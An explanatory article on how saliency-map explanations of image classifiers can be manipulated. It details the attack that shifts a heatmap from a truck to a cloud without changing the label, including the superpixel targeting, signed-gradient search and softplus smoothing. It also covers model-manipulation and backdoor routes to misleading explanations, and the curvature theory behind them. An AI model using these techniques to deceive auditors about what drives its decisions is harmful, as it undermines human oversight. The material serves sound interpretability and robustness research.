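# Moving a saliency map to a chosen region of an image, and why the result can look plausible

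## What does a saliency map show, and what counts as fooling it?

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to a classifier's prediction. Developers use these maps to look for faults in a model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggested that retina specialists might also use them to build trust in a network that grades eye disease. A change to the image too small for a person to see can rearrange the heatmap without changing the classifier's label. An attacker can also choose where the bright area goes, for instance moving it from a truck to the cloud above.

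An image classifier, now usually a neural network, takes in the pixel values of an image $x$ and computes a score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$ it has learned, such as "truck" or "gazelle". The predicted label is the class with the highest score. Many classifiers then convert the scores into probabilities, but explanation methods, the procedures that compute saliency maps, often work on the raw scores. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman pointed out in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) that a probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes have fallen.

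People compute a saliency map to find where in the image the evidence lay, because the scores and the label don't show this. The methods differ considerably in how they measure which pixels mattered.

### How the methods assign scores

Simonyan and colleagues started from a case with an obvious answer. If a class score were just a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but in the close neighbourhood of one particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives of the score. The simple gradient method uses them directly:

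$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

$M_i$ measures how strongly a tiny change in pixel $i$ would affect the class score. Computing this local sensitivity takes only one backward pass through the network.

Local sensitivity can miss a feature that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-input example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so it assigns no importance to $x$, even though $x$ is the only input. This is usually called saturation.

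Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, the gradient times the pixel value is exactly what the pixel adds to the score, which is the motivation for using this product. The product doesn't fix saturation, and it is always zero where the pixel value is zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however much the classifier depends on it.

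Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation by comparing the image with a baseline $x'$, typically an all-black picture:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In effect, the method adds up each pixel's gradient as the image fades in from black. The scores sum to the difference between the classifier's output on the image and on the baseline, a property called completeness. In the saturated example above, with 0 as the baseline, the single input now gets a score of 1, the whole change in output. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

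Integrated gradients requires someone to choose a baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) evaluate a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input half the credit. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives all the credit to the second input, because only that input changed. Both answers are correct for their baseline. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions, so two maps of the same prediction can differ without any tampering.

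DeepLIFT, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), also compares the real input with a reference input. It runs both through the network and records how active each neuron is in both cases. It then passes the difference in output backwards, layer by layer, and divides it among the neurons whose activity differed. The inputs' shares add up to the full difference, and an input can receive a share even when its gradient is zero.

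Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score, which it calls relevance, and works backward to the pixels. At each layer, the method divides a neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, roughly in proportion to the signal each one sent, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. A negative value marks evidence against the class. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) defined the method as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy, so the name covers a family of algorithms. According to Shrikumar and colleagues, the original rules, without the adjustments for numerical stability, are equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor.

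*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) traces the class score back to the network's last convolutional layer rather than all the way to the pixels. That layer outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps, each recording where in the image some learned pattern appeared. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids, and sets negative values in the sum to zero. For the VGG network the heatmap has only 14 by 14 cells, so it shows regions well but no fine detail.

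Two variations on the simple gradient also appear often in the literature on manipulation. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the backward pass, which gives sharper maps. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages their maps. Smilkov and colleagues found little visible gain beyond 50 noisy copies.

### How scores become a picture

These methods produce a list of numbers, often signed and with three values per pixel for red, green and blue. Turning that list into the heatmap a reader sees requires several choices.

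A saliency map has one value per pixel, so the values for the three colour channels must be combined. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value of the three, while Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) add the absolute values in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. Both methods discard the sign, which distinguishes pixels that support the label from pixels that count against it. This may matter little for photographs. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps by taking absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and suggest that the sign often depends only on whether the object is darker or lighter than its surroundings.

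A few pixels usually have far higher scores than the rest. If the colour scale stretches to include them, the map can come out almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the scores at the 99th percentile. Finally, researchers display the map alone or lay it over the photograph. For the overlay, Sundararajan and colleagues scaled the brightness of the image's own pixels by the scores, and for retinal scans they painted positive scores green and negative ones red on a grey copy. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge their coarse grid to the size of the image before they combine it with a finer map. When the photograph is mixed into the map, a sharp edge in the picture can show up as a sharp edge in the heatmap even where the scores have none.

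In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) normalise a saliency map by dividing each pixel's absolute score by the total, so that the map sums to one. A region can therefore brighten because its own raw scores rose or because the scores everywhere else fell, and the map looks the same in both cases. Normalisation also hides the overall scale of the scores, so an image the classifier hardly reacts to can produce as vivid a map as one it reacts to strongly.

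### What counts as fooling a map

The better-known way to attack a classifier is with an adversarial example, an image with a faint added pattern that makes the model predict the wrong label. A person who sees the image and the label can notice this attack when the label is plainly wrong, such as "ostrich" for a picture of a truck. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) considers the case where the person also sees the explanation. An attacker may then alter the label, the explanation, or both. The attacks discussed here alter only the explanation and leave the label unchanged.

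Ghorbani and colleagues call an interpretation fragile if someone can produce an image that looks the same to a person and gets the same label, yet has a substantially different map. As an optimisation problem, with $I(x)$ for the normalised map and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the change added to the image:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{label}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{label}(x)$$

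Here $D$ is some measure of how much the map has changed, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation bound, the most that any single pixel value may change. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a bound of 8 allows a shift of about 3 per cent of the range. The bound applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can alter all of them at once. Both quantities are only proxies for visible change, $\epsilon$ in the image and $D$ in the map. To separate deliberate attacks from ordinary fragility, Ghorbani and colleagues also shift every pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random as a baseline.

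The problem above keeps only the winning class fixed, so the classifier's confidence in that class may change. Dombrowski and colleagues impose the stricter condition that the whole output vector stay approximately constant, which rules out attacks that an observer could spot from a sudden drop in confidence.

Within these limits, attackers can have quite different aims, the least demanding of which is to scramble the map. Ghorbani and colleagues do this either by reducing the share of the total importance held by the $k$ pixels that originally scored highest, or by moving the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible from its original position. Both methods are meant to move importance away from where it was, but the attacker doesn't choose where it goes.

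A region-targeted attack does choose. The attacker marks out a target region $A$ and maximises

$$\sum_{i \in A} I_i(x + \delta)$$

Because the map sums to one, the sum of the scores inside $A$ is the fraction of all importance that falls there. This fraction doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed within $A$ or within the rest of the image.

An even more ambitious attack tries to reproduce a complete target map. Dombrowski and colleagues choose a heatmap, which may come from a different photograph, and look for a perturbation that makes the explanation method return something close to it. This requires controlling the score of every pixel, rather than only the total score in a region.

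The meaning of "targeted" varies between papers. Ghorbani and colleagues use it for attacks that move saliency to a chosen region. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reserves it for attacks that enforce a specific explanation, and Dombrowski and colleagues describe earlier work on small image changes as untargeted. A claim that "targeted attacks succeed" may therefore concern either a region or a full map, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

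### Changing the image or changing the model

All of the attacks above are input manipulation: the model stays as it is and the image changes. The alternative is model manipulation, in which someone adjusts the network's weights so that its maps mislead on ordinary, untouched images. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, put the two side by side. With $f$ for the model and $g(f, x)$ for the explanation of its prediction on $x$, input manipulation replaces $x$ with $x'$ such that

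$$f(x) \approx f(x') \quad \text{but} \quad g(f, x) \neq g(f, x')$$

Model manipulation replaces $f$ with $f'$ such that, for every image $x$ in the data,

$$f(x) \approx f'(x) \quad \text{but} \quad g(f, x) \neq g(f', x)$$

Input manipulation and model manipulation differ in who can carry them out and what traces they leave. Input manipulation requires control over the particular image being examined, and the simplest versions also require access to the model's gradients. An investigator who has the original photograph can compare it with the altered one. Model manipulation requires control over the weights, which the party under audit normally has, and it leaves no trace in the image. Backdoor attacks combine the two methods. The attacker trains a model to behave normally unless the input contains a trigger pattern, which changes the explanation.

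### Faithfulness and plausibility

We can call a manipulated map misleading only if we have some idea of what a good map would be. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. The paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally well to images.

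An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful to how the model reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an added component that writes a justification for each decision, having learned from justifications written by humans. Its justifications will sound reasonable because it learned to imitate human ones, but nothing ties them to how the model decided. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Simple gradient maps tend to look like scattered specks, and Smilkov and colleagues concede that the specks may mark pixels that really are central to the decision. Such a map would be faithful, but hardly anyone would find it convincing.

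Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. They also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already knew how the model reasoned would not need an explanation. A heatmap that neatly covers the truck therefore does not prove that the classifier used the truck, although readers tend to find such maps persuasive.

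According to Jacovi and Goldberg, much of the literature on testing faithfulness assumes that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning was similar too. Under this assumption, a method that returns very different maps for an image and a barely altered copy must be unfaithful on at least one of them. The assumption may not hold, because an unchanged label does not by itself guarantee that the model computed it the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that strict faithfulness is attainable, because any explanation simplifies the model and will fail to match it on some input. They would prefer researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given neighbourhood of inputs.

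## How was the map moved from a truck to the cloud above it?

Ghorbani and colleagues demonstrated a region-targeted attack on a photograph of a truck with a cloud above it. SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, correctly labels the photograph "trailer truck". They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. The label stayed the same, but the focus of the saliency map moved to the cloud. They report this result for all three explanation methods they tested, which were the simple gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients.

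Ghorbani and colleagues first posted the paper as a preprint in October 2017. An early version had two attacks that scramble a map without moving it to a chosen region. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2019 adds the targeted attack, for an attacker who wants the new map to mean something to its reader. It also mentions a doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy.

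Together with its two constraints, the region-targeted attack is

$$\max_{\delta}\; \sum_{i \in A} I_i(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{label}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{label}(x)$$

Here $A$ is the cloud and $\epsilon$ is 8. The attacker fixes the region before the search begins.

### Choosing the cloud

The formula works for any set of pixels, even a plain rectangle. Ghorbani and colleagues outlined the cloud with superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A rectangle would have included some sky and cut off some of the cloud, and a rectangular highlight in the heatmap would look odd.

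They used an algorithm called SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), described in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods* (Achanta, Shaji and colleagues, 2011). The user chooses an approximate number of superpixels, $k$. For an image of $N$ pixels, SLIC places $k$ cluster centres on a regular grid with spacing $S = \sqrt{N/k}$, then moves each one slightly away from edges and noisy pixels. An image of 320 by 240 pixels with 100 superpixels would have a centre about every 28 pixels.

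Each pixel then joins the nearest centre, where "nearest" takes both colour and position into account:

$$d = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

Here $d_c$ is the difference in colour between the pixel and the centre, $d_s$ is the distance between them in the image, and $m$ sets how much distance counts. Increasing $m$ makes the patches more compact and regular, but they follow the edges in the picture less closely. SLIC then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats the assignment. Ten rounds are enough for most images. A last pass reassigns pixels that are cut off from the rest of their patch.

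A white cloud against a blue sky suits this procedure. Pixels on either side of the cloud's edge are close together but differ in colour, so they tend to join different centres, which puts a superpixel boundary along the edge. Achanta and colleagues tested how well SLIC finds such edges on 300 photographs in which people had outlined the objects by hand. With about 500 superpixels per image, 82 per cent of the hand-drawn edges lay within two pixels of a superpixel boundary.

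When the target is a superpixel, raising the importance scores inside it can give the bright area the outline of something in the photograph that a reader can name. But SLIC uses only colour and position, with no information about objects, so it may split a large cloud into several patches or merge a pale cloud with a pale sky. A person still has to decide which patches make up the cloud.

### Searching for the perturbation

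The search starts from the original photograph, $x^0 = x$, and repeats the same step 300 times. At each step, the computer calculates the saliency map of the current image and adds up the scores inside the target region. Call this sum $s$. It then works out, for each pixel value, whether an increase or a decrease would raise $s$, and moves the value by $\alpha = 0.5$ in that direction:

$$x^{p} = x^{p-1} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, s(x^{p-1})\big)$$

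The sign function keeps only the sign of each derivative, so a pixel with a slight effect on $s$ changes by as much as a pixel with a large effect. This makes sense when the bound applies to each pixel separately, because changing one pixel less does not allow another to change more.

After each step, the algorithm clips the image so that no value differs from its original by more than 8. A value can reach this limit in 16 steps in one direction, and without clipping, 300 steps could shift it by 150. Later steps are still useful because the best direction for one pixel depends on the values of the others, so a pixel at its upper limit may later move back down.

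The step itself doesn't prevent the label from changing. The algorithm checks labels only at the end, across up to 300 altered images. It discards any that the network no longer classifies as "trailer truck" and returns the remaining image with the highest $s$. If the label had changed in all of them, the attack would have failed on that photograph. In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) consider it an improvement on this attack that Dombrowski and colleagues place a stricter condition on the model's outputs.

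The explanation method is one of the algorithm's inputs, so the attacker runs a separate search for each method. A simple gradient map takes one backward pass through the network, but integrated gradients takes far more computation. Ghorbani and colleagues combined the gradients at 100 points between a reference image and the photograph, which comes to 30,000 gradients over 300 steps, and the search must also differentiate the resulting maps. For both integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on ImageNet, they used a reference image filled with the data set's average value for each colour channel. All of these calculations require the network's weights, so someone who can only submit images and see the labels cannot run the attack in this form.

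### Why the search needs a smoother network

The search described so far would not start on a network built with ReLU, as SqueezeNet and many other image classifiers are.

ReLU has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. A network that combines ReLUs with weighted sums divides the space of possible images into a huge number of small regions. Within each region, the class score is a linear function of the pixel values, so its gradient is constant. A tiny change to the image therefore leaves the simple gradient map unchanged, unless the change moves the image into another region. The derivative of $s$ is zero for every pixel, so the search has no direction to follow.

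The map jumps when the image crosses into a neighbouring region, and the derivative before the jump contains no information about what lies beyond it.

To get around this, Ghorbani and colleagues replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus while they computed the perturbation. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, give the formula:

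$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta z}\right)$$

Softplus looks like ReLU with the corner rounded off, and a larger $\beta$ makes the corner sharper. With $\beta = 10$, the slope is about 0.27 at $z = -0.1$, 0.5 at zero and 0.73 at $z = 0.1$, whereas ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Because the softplus slope changes gradually, its derivative is no longer zero. A small change in a pixel therefore produces a small change in the map, and the search can find which changes increase the cloud's share.

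Ghorbani and colleagues report that the images they generated using the smooth substitute network were also effective against the original ReLU network, which was not guaranteed. An auditor who ran the unmodified classifier on the altered photograph would therefore still get a misleading map.

### Measuring how much a map has changed

The paper's two scrambling attacks use the same loop and differ only in the quantity that the search tries to increase. In the top-k attack, $B$ is the set of $k$ pixels that scored highest in the original map, and the search maximises

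$$-\sum_{i \in B} I_i(x+\delta)$$

The mass-centre attack maximises the shift in the heatmap's centre:

$$\big\| C(x+\delta) - C(x) \big\|_2$$

The centre $C$ is the average position of all the pixels, weighted by their importance. Ghorbani and colleagues chose it because the centre of a heatmap often catches a viewer's attention. A large shift in $C$ doesn't necessarily put the focus on an object, since scattered important pixels on the far side of the image will also move the centre towards them.

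Both attacks can run automatically on a large sample because neither requires anyone to pick a region. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly drew 512 ImageNet photographs from those that SqueezeNet classified correctly, and used two measures to compare the maps before and after each attack.

Top-k intersection is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that the two maps share. With $k = 1{,}000$, a value of 0.3 means that 300 of the original top 1,000 pixels are still in the top 1,000. In an image of 50,000 pixels, two unrelated maps would share about 20 of their top 1,000 by chance.

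Spearman's rank correlation uses every pixel. It ranks the pixels by importance in each map and compares the two rankings. If $r_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$, and there are $n$ pixels with no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means the order is unchanged, and a value near 0 means the old order does not help predict the new one. Later papers often use Kendall's rank correlation instead, which *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) defines as the proportion of pixel pairs that keep the same order. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) lists all three among the ranking measures researchers use to test how sensitive a map is to changes in the input.

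### The results on 512 images

Ghorbani and colleagues used random noise as a baseline. At a given bound, this noise is as large as any attack can be, so any extra damage an attack does comes from the pattern of its changes rather than their size.

Noise alone had a surprisingly large effect. At a bound of 8, the original and noisy images shared on average less than 30 per cent of their top 1,000 pixels for all three explanation methods. Both attacks changed the maps far more than noise did on both measures, and Ghorbani and colleagues found significant changes even at a bound of 2. The two attacks scored about the same. The AAAI version adds that the predicted label stayed the same in every image and that the network's confidence did not change significantly.

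The figure for noise is a top-k intersection, which measures only whether the same pixels are among the k most important, not how far the importance has moved. If every bright speck in a map shifted one pixel to the left, the overlap could fall almost to zero, even though the heatmap would look practically the same to a person. Something like this seems to have happened with the noise, since Ghorbani and colleagues report that it did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, though small patches of importance were sensitive to it. The result is a good reason to distrust the score of an individual pixel, but it does not mean that random noise will move a map from a truck to a cloud.

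They found that a third measure, the distance the centre of mass had moved, corresponded best to how different two maps looked. The mass-centre attack moved the centre of mass further than the top-k attack did, as expected, because it is designed to maximise that distance. It also caused the most visible change in their example images.

Integrated gradients was the most robust method against both noise and attacks. Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked a small network that they had trained to 73 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller images. The attacks again changed the maps more than noise did, but these maps were harder to disturb than those for ImageNet. This fits the paper's argument that inputs with more pixels tend to be more fragile.

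### Why the targeted attack has no success rate

These averages do not cover the attack that moved the map to the cloud, for which the paper gives example images but no average success rate. Ghorbani and colleagues explain that they could not obtain averages because the attack is meant to produce a change in meaning and needs a target area in each image.

Choosing a sensible target in each of 512 photographs would take work but seems feasible. Someone could mark one background superpixel in each photograph and report the marked region's average share of the importance before and after the attack. The search already computes this share at every step.

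Without such a test, the truck example shows that the attack can work, but not how often. We don't know whether it is easier to move the map to a cloud than to a patch of road, or whether a small or distant region is harder to target. We also don't know which explanation method is hardest to steer. Integrated gradients was the hardest to attack in the two scrambling attacks, but that may or may not hold for steering. Papers normally illustrate an attack with a case where it worked well, so the truck may be an unusually clear success.

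Much of the later work used the attack that was easier to score. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) tests its defence with the iterative attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues and measures the overlap of the top $k$ pixels. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) uses the top-k attack, with 50 steps and a bound of 8. Both papers measure how far a map moves from its original focus, but not whether an attacker could move it to a chosen region.

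Two later papers ran the targeted attack on many images by aiming at a fixed or random region instead of picking a recognisable object, such as a cloud, in each one. This makes it possible to average the results. *DANCE* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) always aimed at the same 4 by 4 block of pixels in the bottom-right corner. Carbone and colleagues aimed at a randomly chosen region covering 20 per cent of the pixels, in 500 small pictures of clothing from the Fashion MNIST data set, and ran the attack for only 10 steps.

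Both papers tested defences and measured how much the whole map changed. Lu and colleagues divided the size of the change in the map by the size of the change in the image, while Carbone and colleagues counted how many of the most relevant pixels stayed the same. A map can change a great deal on either measure without the target region becoming brighter.

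## Why can the map move while the label stays, and is the new map false?

An invented classifier with only two inputs is enough to reproduce the move from truck to cloud. Let $t$ measure how much of a truck the image contains, from 0 for none to 1 for a complete one, and let $c$ be the brightness of the cloud on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for "truck" is

$$S = 3t + 0.05\sin(200c)$$

Almost all of this score comes from the truck. The cloud only adds a ripple, which never shifts the score by more than 0.05 in either direction. But the ripple is fast, completing a full cycle whenever $c$ changes by about 0.03, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

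The simple gradient method needs two derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial t} = 3, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial c} = 10\cos(200c)$$

At $t = 1$ and $c \approx 0.793$, the sine is at a peak, so the cloud's derivative is zero and the whole map is on the truck. Brightening the cloud by 2/255 moves the sine a quarter of a cycle, to the point where it falls fastest. The cloud's derivative becomes about −10, while the truck's is still 3. Dividing the absolute values by their total gives the cloud about 10/13 of the importance.

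| | Original image | Cloud brightened by 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.05 | 3.00 |
| Truck's share of the map | 100% | 23% |
| Cloud's share of the map | 0% | 77% |
| Score without the cloud ($c = 0$) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Score without the truck ($t = 0$) | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Removing the cloud barely changes the score of either image. Removing the truck costs 3 points in both.

The cloud's derivative can reach 10 because it is the ripple's height times its frequency, 0.05 × 200. A ripple half as high and twice as fast would give the same map with half the effect on the score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, also use a ripple. They add a sine wave of height $\epsilon$ and frequency $m$ to a network's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The loss changes by at most $\epsilon$, but the gradient,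 summed over $D$ pixel values, can change by as much as $m \times \epsilon \times D$, which has no upper limit as $m$ grows.

In real networks too, derivatives can change a lot between images that look the same. Smilkov and colleagues added one sample of very faint random noise to a photograph and followed the derivatives of a single pixel along the straight line between the two versions. The two versions look identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. Yet the pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue changed significantly, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. This example covers only one pixel in one photograph, but Smilkov and colleagues also point out that nothing in ordinary training makes derivatives vary smoothly. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) repeats their explanation that the jumps are often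 artefacts of a network built from flat pieces.

The example doesn't cover every explanation method. Integrated gradients, with $t = 0$ and $c = 0$ as the baseline, would give the truck 3 points and the cloud at most 0.05 in both images, because the ripple's ups and downs cancel along the path from the baseline. The split is this clean because the truck and the cloud contribute separately to the score. In a real network the pixels interact, and Ghorbani and colleagues also moved integrated gradients maps.

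### Why the map can change more than the score

For a small perturbation $\delta$, two standard approximations describe the change in the gradient and the change in the score:

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

$$S(x+\delta) - S(x) \approx \nabla S(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry for pixels $i$ and $j$ measures how quickly the derivative for pixel $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. Ghorbani and colleagues use the first formula to explain the attack.

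At the peak in the truck example, the cloud's entry is the only nonzero one in $H$, and it equals $-0.05 \times 200^2 = -2{,}000$. Multiplying it by a perturbation of 0.0078 gives a predicted change of about −16 in the cloud's derivative. The true change is −10, because the ripple's curvature shrinks during the step. In the second formula, the first term is zero at the peak and the other is about −0.06, close to the true change of −0.05. The Hessian appears in both formulas, but it is multiplied by $\delta$ once for the map and twice for the score. Since $\delta$ is small, a large Hessian can change the map a lot while hardly changing the score, provided that $\delta$ also has little or no component along the gradient.

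In a linear model, $S = w \cdot x$, the Hessian is zero and the gradient is $w$ for every image. No perturbation can change the gradient map, so the attack needs some non-linearity in the model.

A ReLU network's Hessian is also zero inside each linear region, so the formula applies to the softplus version that the attack uses.

### Why larger images are more exposed

To study the effect of image size, Ghorbani and colleagues use the simplest non-linear model, a weighted sum of the pixels passed through one curved function $q$, so that $S = q(w \cdot x)$. The relative change in the importance of each pixel is then

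$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)\; q''(w\cdot x)}{q'(w\cdot x)}$$

If the attacker changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w \cdot \delta$ equals $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that preprocessing and training keep the length of $w$ (the square root of its summed squares) roughly fixed, but the sum of the absolute weights can still grow with the number of pixels. If $d$ weights are all the same size and their squares add up to 1, their absolute values add up to $\sqrt{d}$. That is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels) and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image, so the same invisible change per pixel would have about seven times the effect on the larger image.

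As mentioned earlier, the ImageNet maps were more fragile, which agrees with this calculation. But the two sets of maps came from different networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image size.

This simple model is also limited as an account of the truck and the cloud, because every pixel's score changes by the same proportion. A normalised map would therefore not change at all. The perturbation that changes the gradient most also changes the model's output score most.

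Moving importance from one place to another takes at least two hidden units. In a network with one layer of them, the gradient is

$$\nabla S = \sum_j v_j\, q'(w_j\cdot x)\, w_j$$

Each hidden unit $j$ adds its own pattern of weights, $w_j$, to the map, and the pattern's strength depends on the slope $q'$ at the unit's current input. Suppose one unit's pattern covers the truck and another's covers the cloud. A perturbation that pushes the cloud unit onto a steeper part of its curve, or the truck unit onto a flatter part, will shift the map towards the cloud.

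### Directions that leave the prediction alone

Such a perturbation is useful to an attacker only if it leaves the label unchanged. For the network with one hidden layer, Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the patterns $w_j$ are perpendicular to one another. The gradient then changes fastest along a single pattern, the one belonging to the unit with the strongest combination of curvature and weight, while the score changes fastest along a mixture of all the patterns. They conclude that these two directions are not parallel, which is a weaker claim than the "orthogonality" in the heading of their proof. But the angle between them can be wide. It would be about 84 degrees if 100 hidden units contributed equally to the score.

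They also measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a version of their small network retrained with softplus. They present the results as a histogram without stating an average, and conclude that the fragility of a map can be orthogonal to the fragility of the prediction. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle, so an angle close to 90 degrees would mean only that the two directions have little to do with each other.

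Counting dimensions also helps explain why many perturbations leave the prediction unchanged. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 class scores. For very small perturbations, keeping all 1,000 scores constant rules out at most 1,000 independent directions and leaves more than 149,000. An attacker who only needs to preserve the label has even more freedom. How much these perturbations can change the map depends on the network's curvature.

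### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a theorem. All the images that give the winning class exactly the same score as the original form a surface in the space of possible images, just as all the points at one altitude form a contour line on a hillside. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, as the steepest way uphill is perpendicular to a contour line. If the surface bends sharply, a small move along it can change the gradient's direction a lot without changing the score.

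The theorem uses the gradient scaled to length 1, $h(x) = \nabla S(x)/\|\nabla S(x)\|$, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels as it was. For two images $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface,

$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

The left-hand side is the change in the map. Since both gradients have length 1, it can never exceed 2.

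$\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest principal curvature, in absolute value, anywhere on the surface near $p$. The principal curvatures measure how fast the perpendicular turns as one moves across the surface in different directions. A flat surface has zero curvature, and a circle of radius $r$ has curvature $1/r$. In the proof, the curvature is the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. This connects the theorem to the earlier formula and means that a map is easier to turn where the score changes little with the image.

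$d_g(p, p_0)$ is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two images. If the surface is crumpled, this path can be much longer than the straight line between them. Dombrowski and colleagues stress this because the longer path allows two images that look almost identical to have very different maps.

In the last expression, $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus function. The constant $C$ comes from products of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, divided by the smallest gradient length in the neighbourhood, so the theorem requires the gradient to stay above some minimum length. It also requires a softplus network and a surface that is a single connected piece near the image.

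This is an upper limit on the damage, so a large limit doesn't prove that a damaging perturbation exists. In the truck example, the surface of constant score is a wavy line with a maximum curvature of about 667. Keeping the score at exactly 3.05 while the cloud brightens by 2/255 means raising $t$ by 0.017, and the path along the wavy line is about 0.019 long. Multiplying the maximum curvature by the path length gives a limit of nearly 13. The scaled gradient actually changes by about 1.2 and could not have changed by more than 2, so the limit guarantees nothing here. For a ReLU network, which corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, the limit is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that a smaller $\beta$ gives a tighter limit, which is why they smooth maps as a defence.

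The proof covers only the simple gradient method. Dombrowski and colleagues expect similar results for methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation, because those maps responded in much the same way in their experiments.

If curvature is the cause, networks with less curvature should have steadier maps. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) give some evidence for this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They argue that training with a larger learning rate, which adjusts the weights in larger steps, tends to produce networks with less curvature, measured by the input Hessian. Their proof relies on idealised assumptions about training. In their experiments, which included the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, larger learning rates made gradient maps harder to manipulate.

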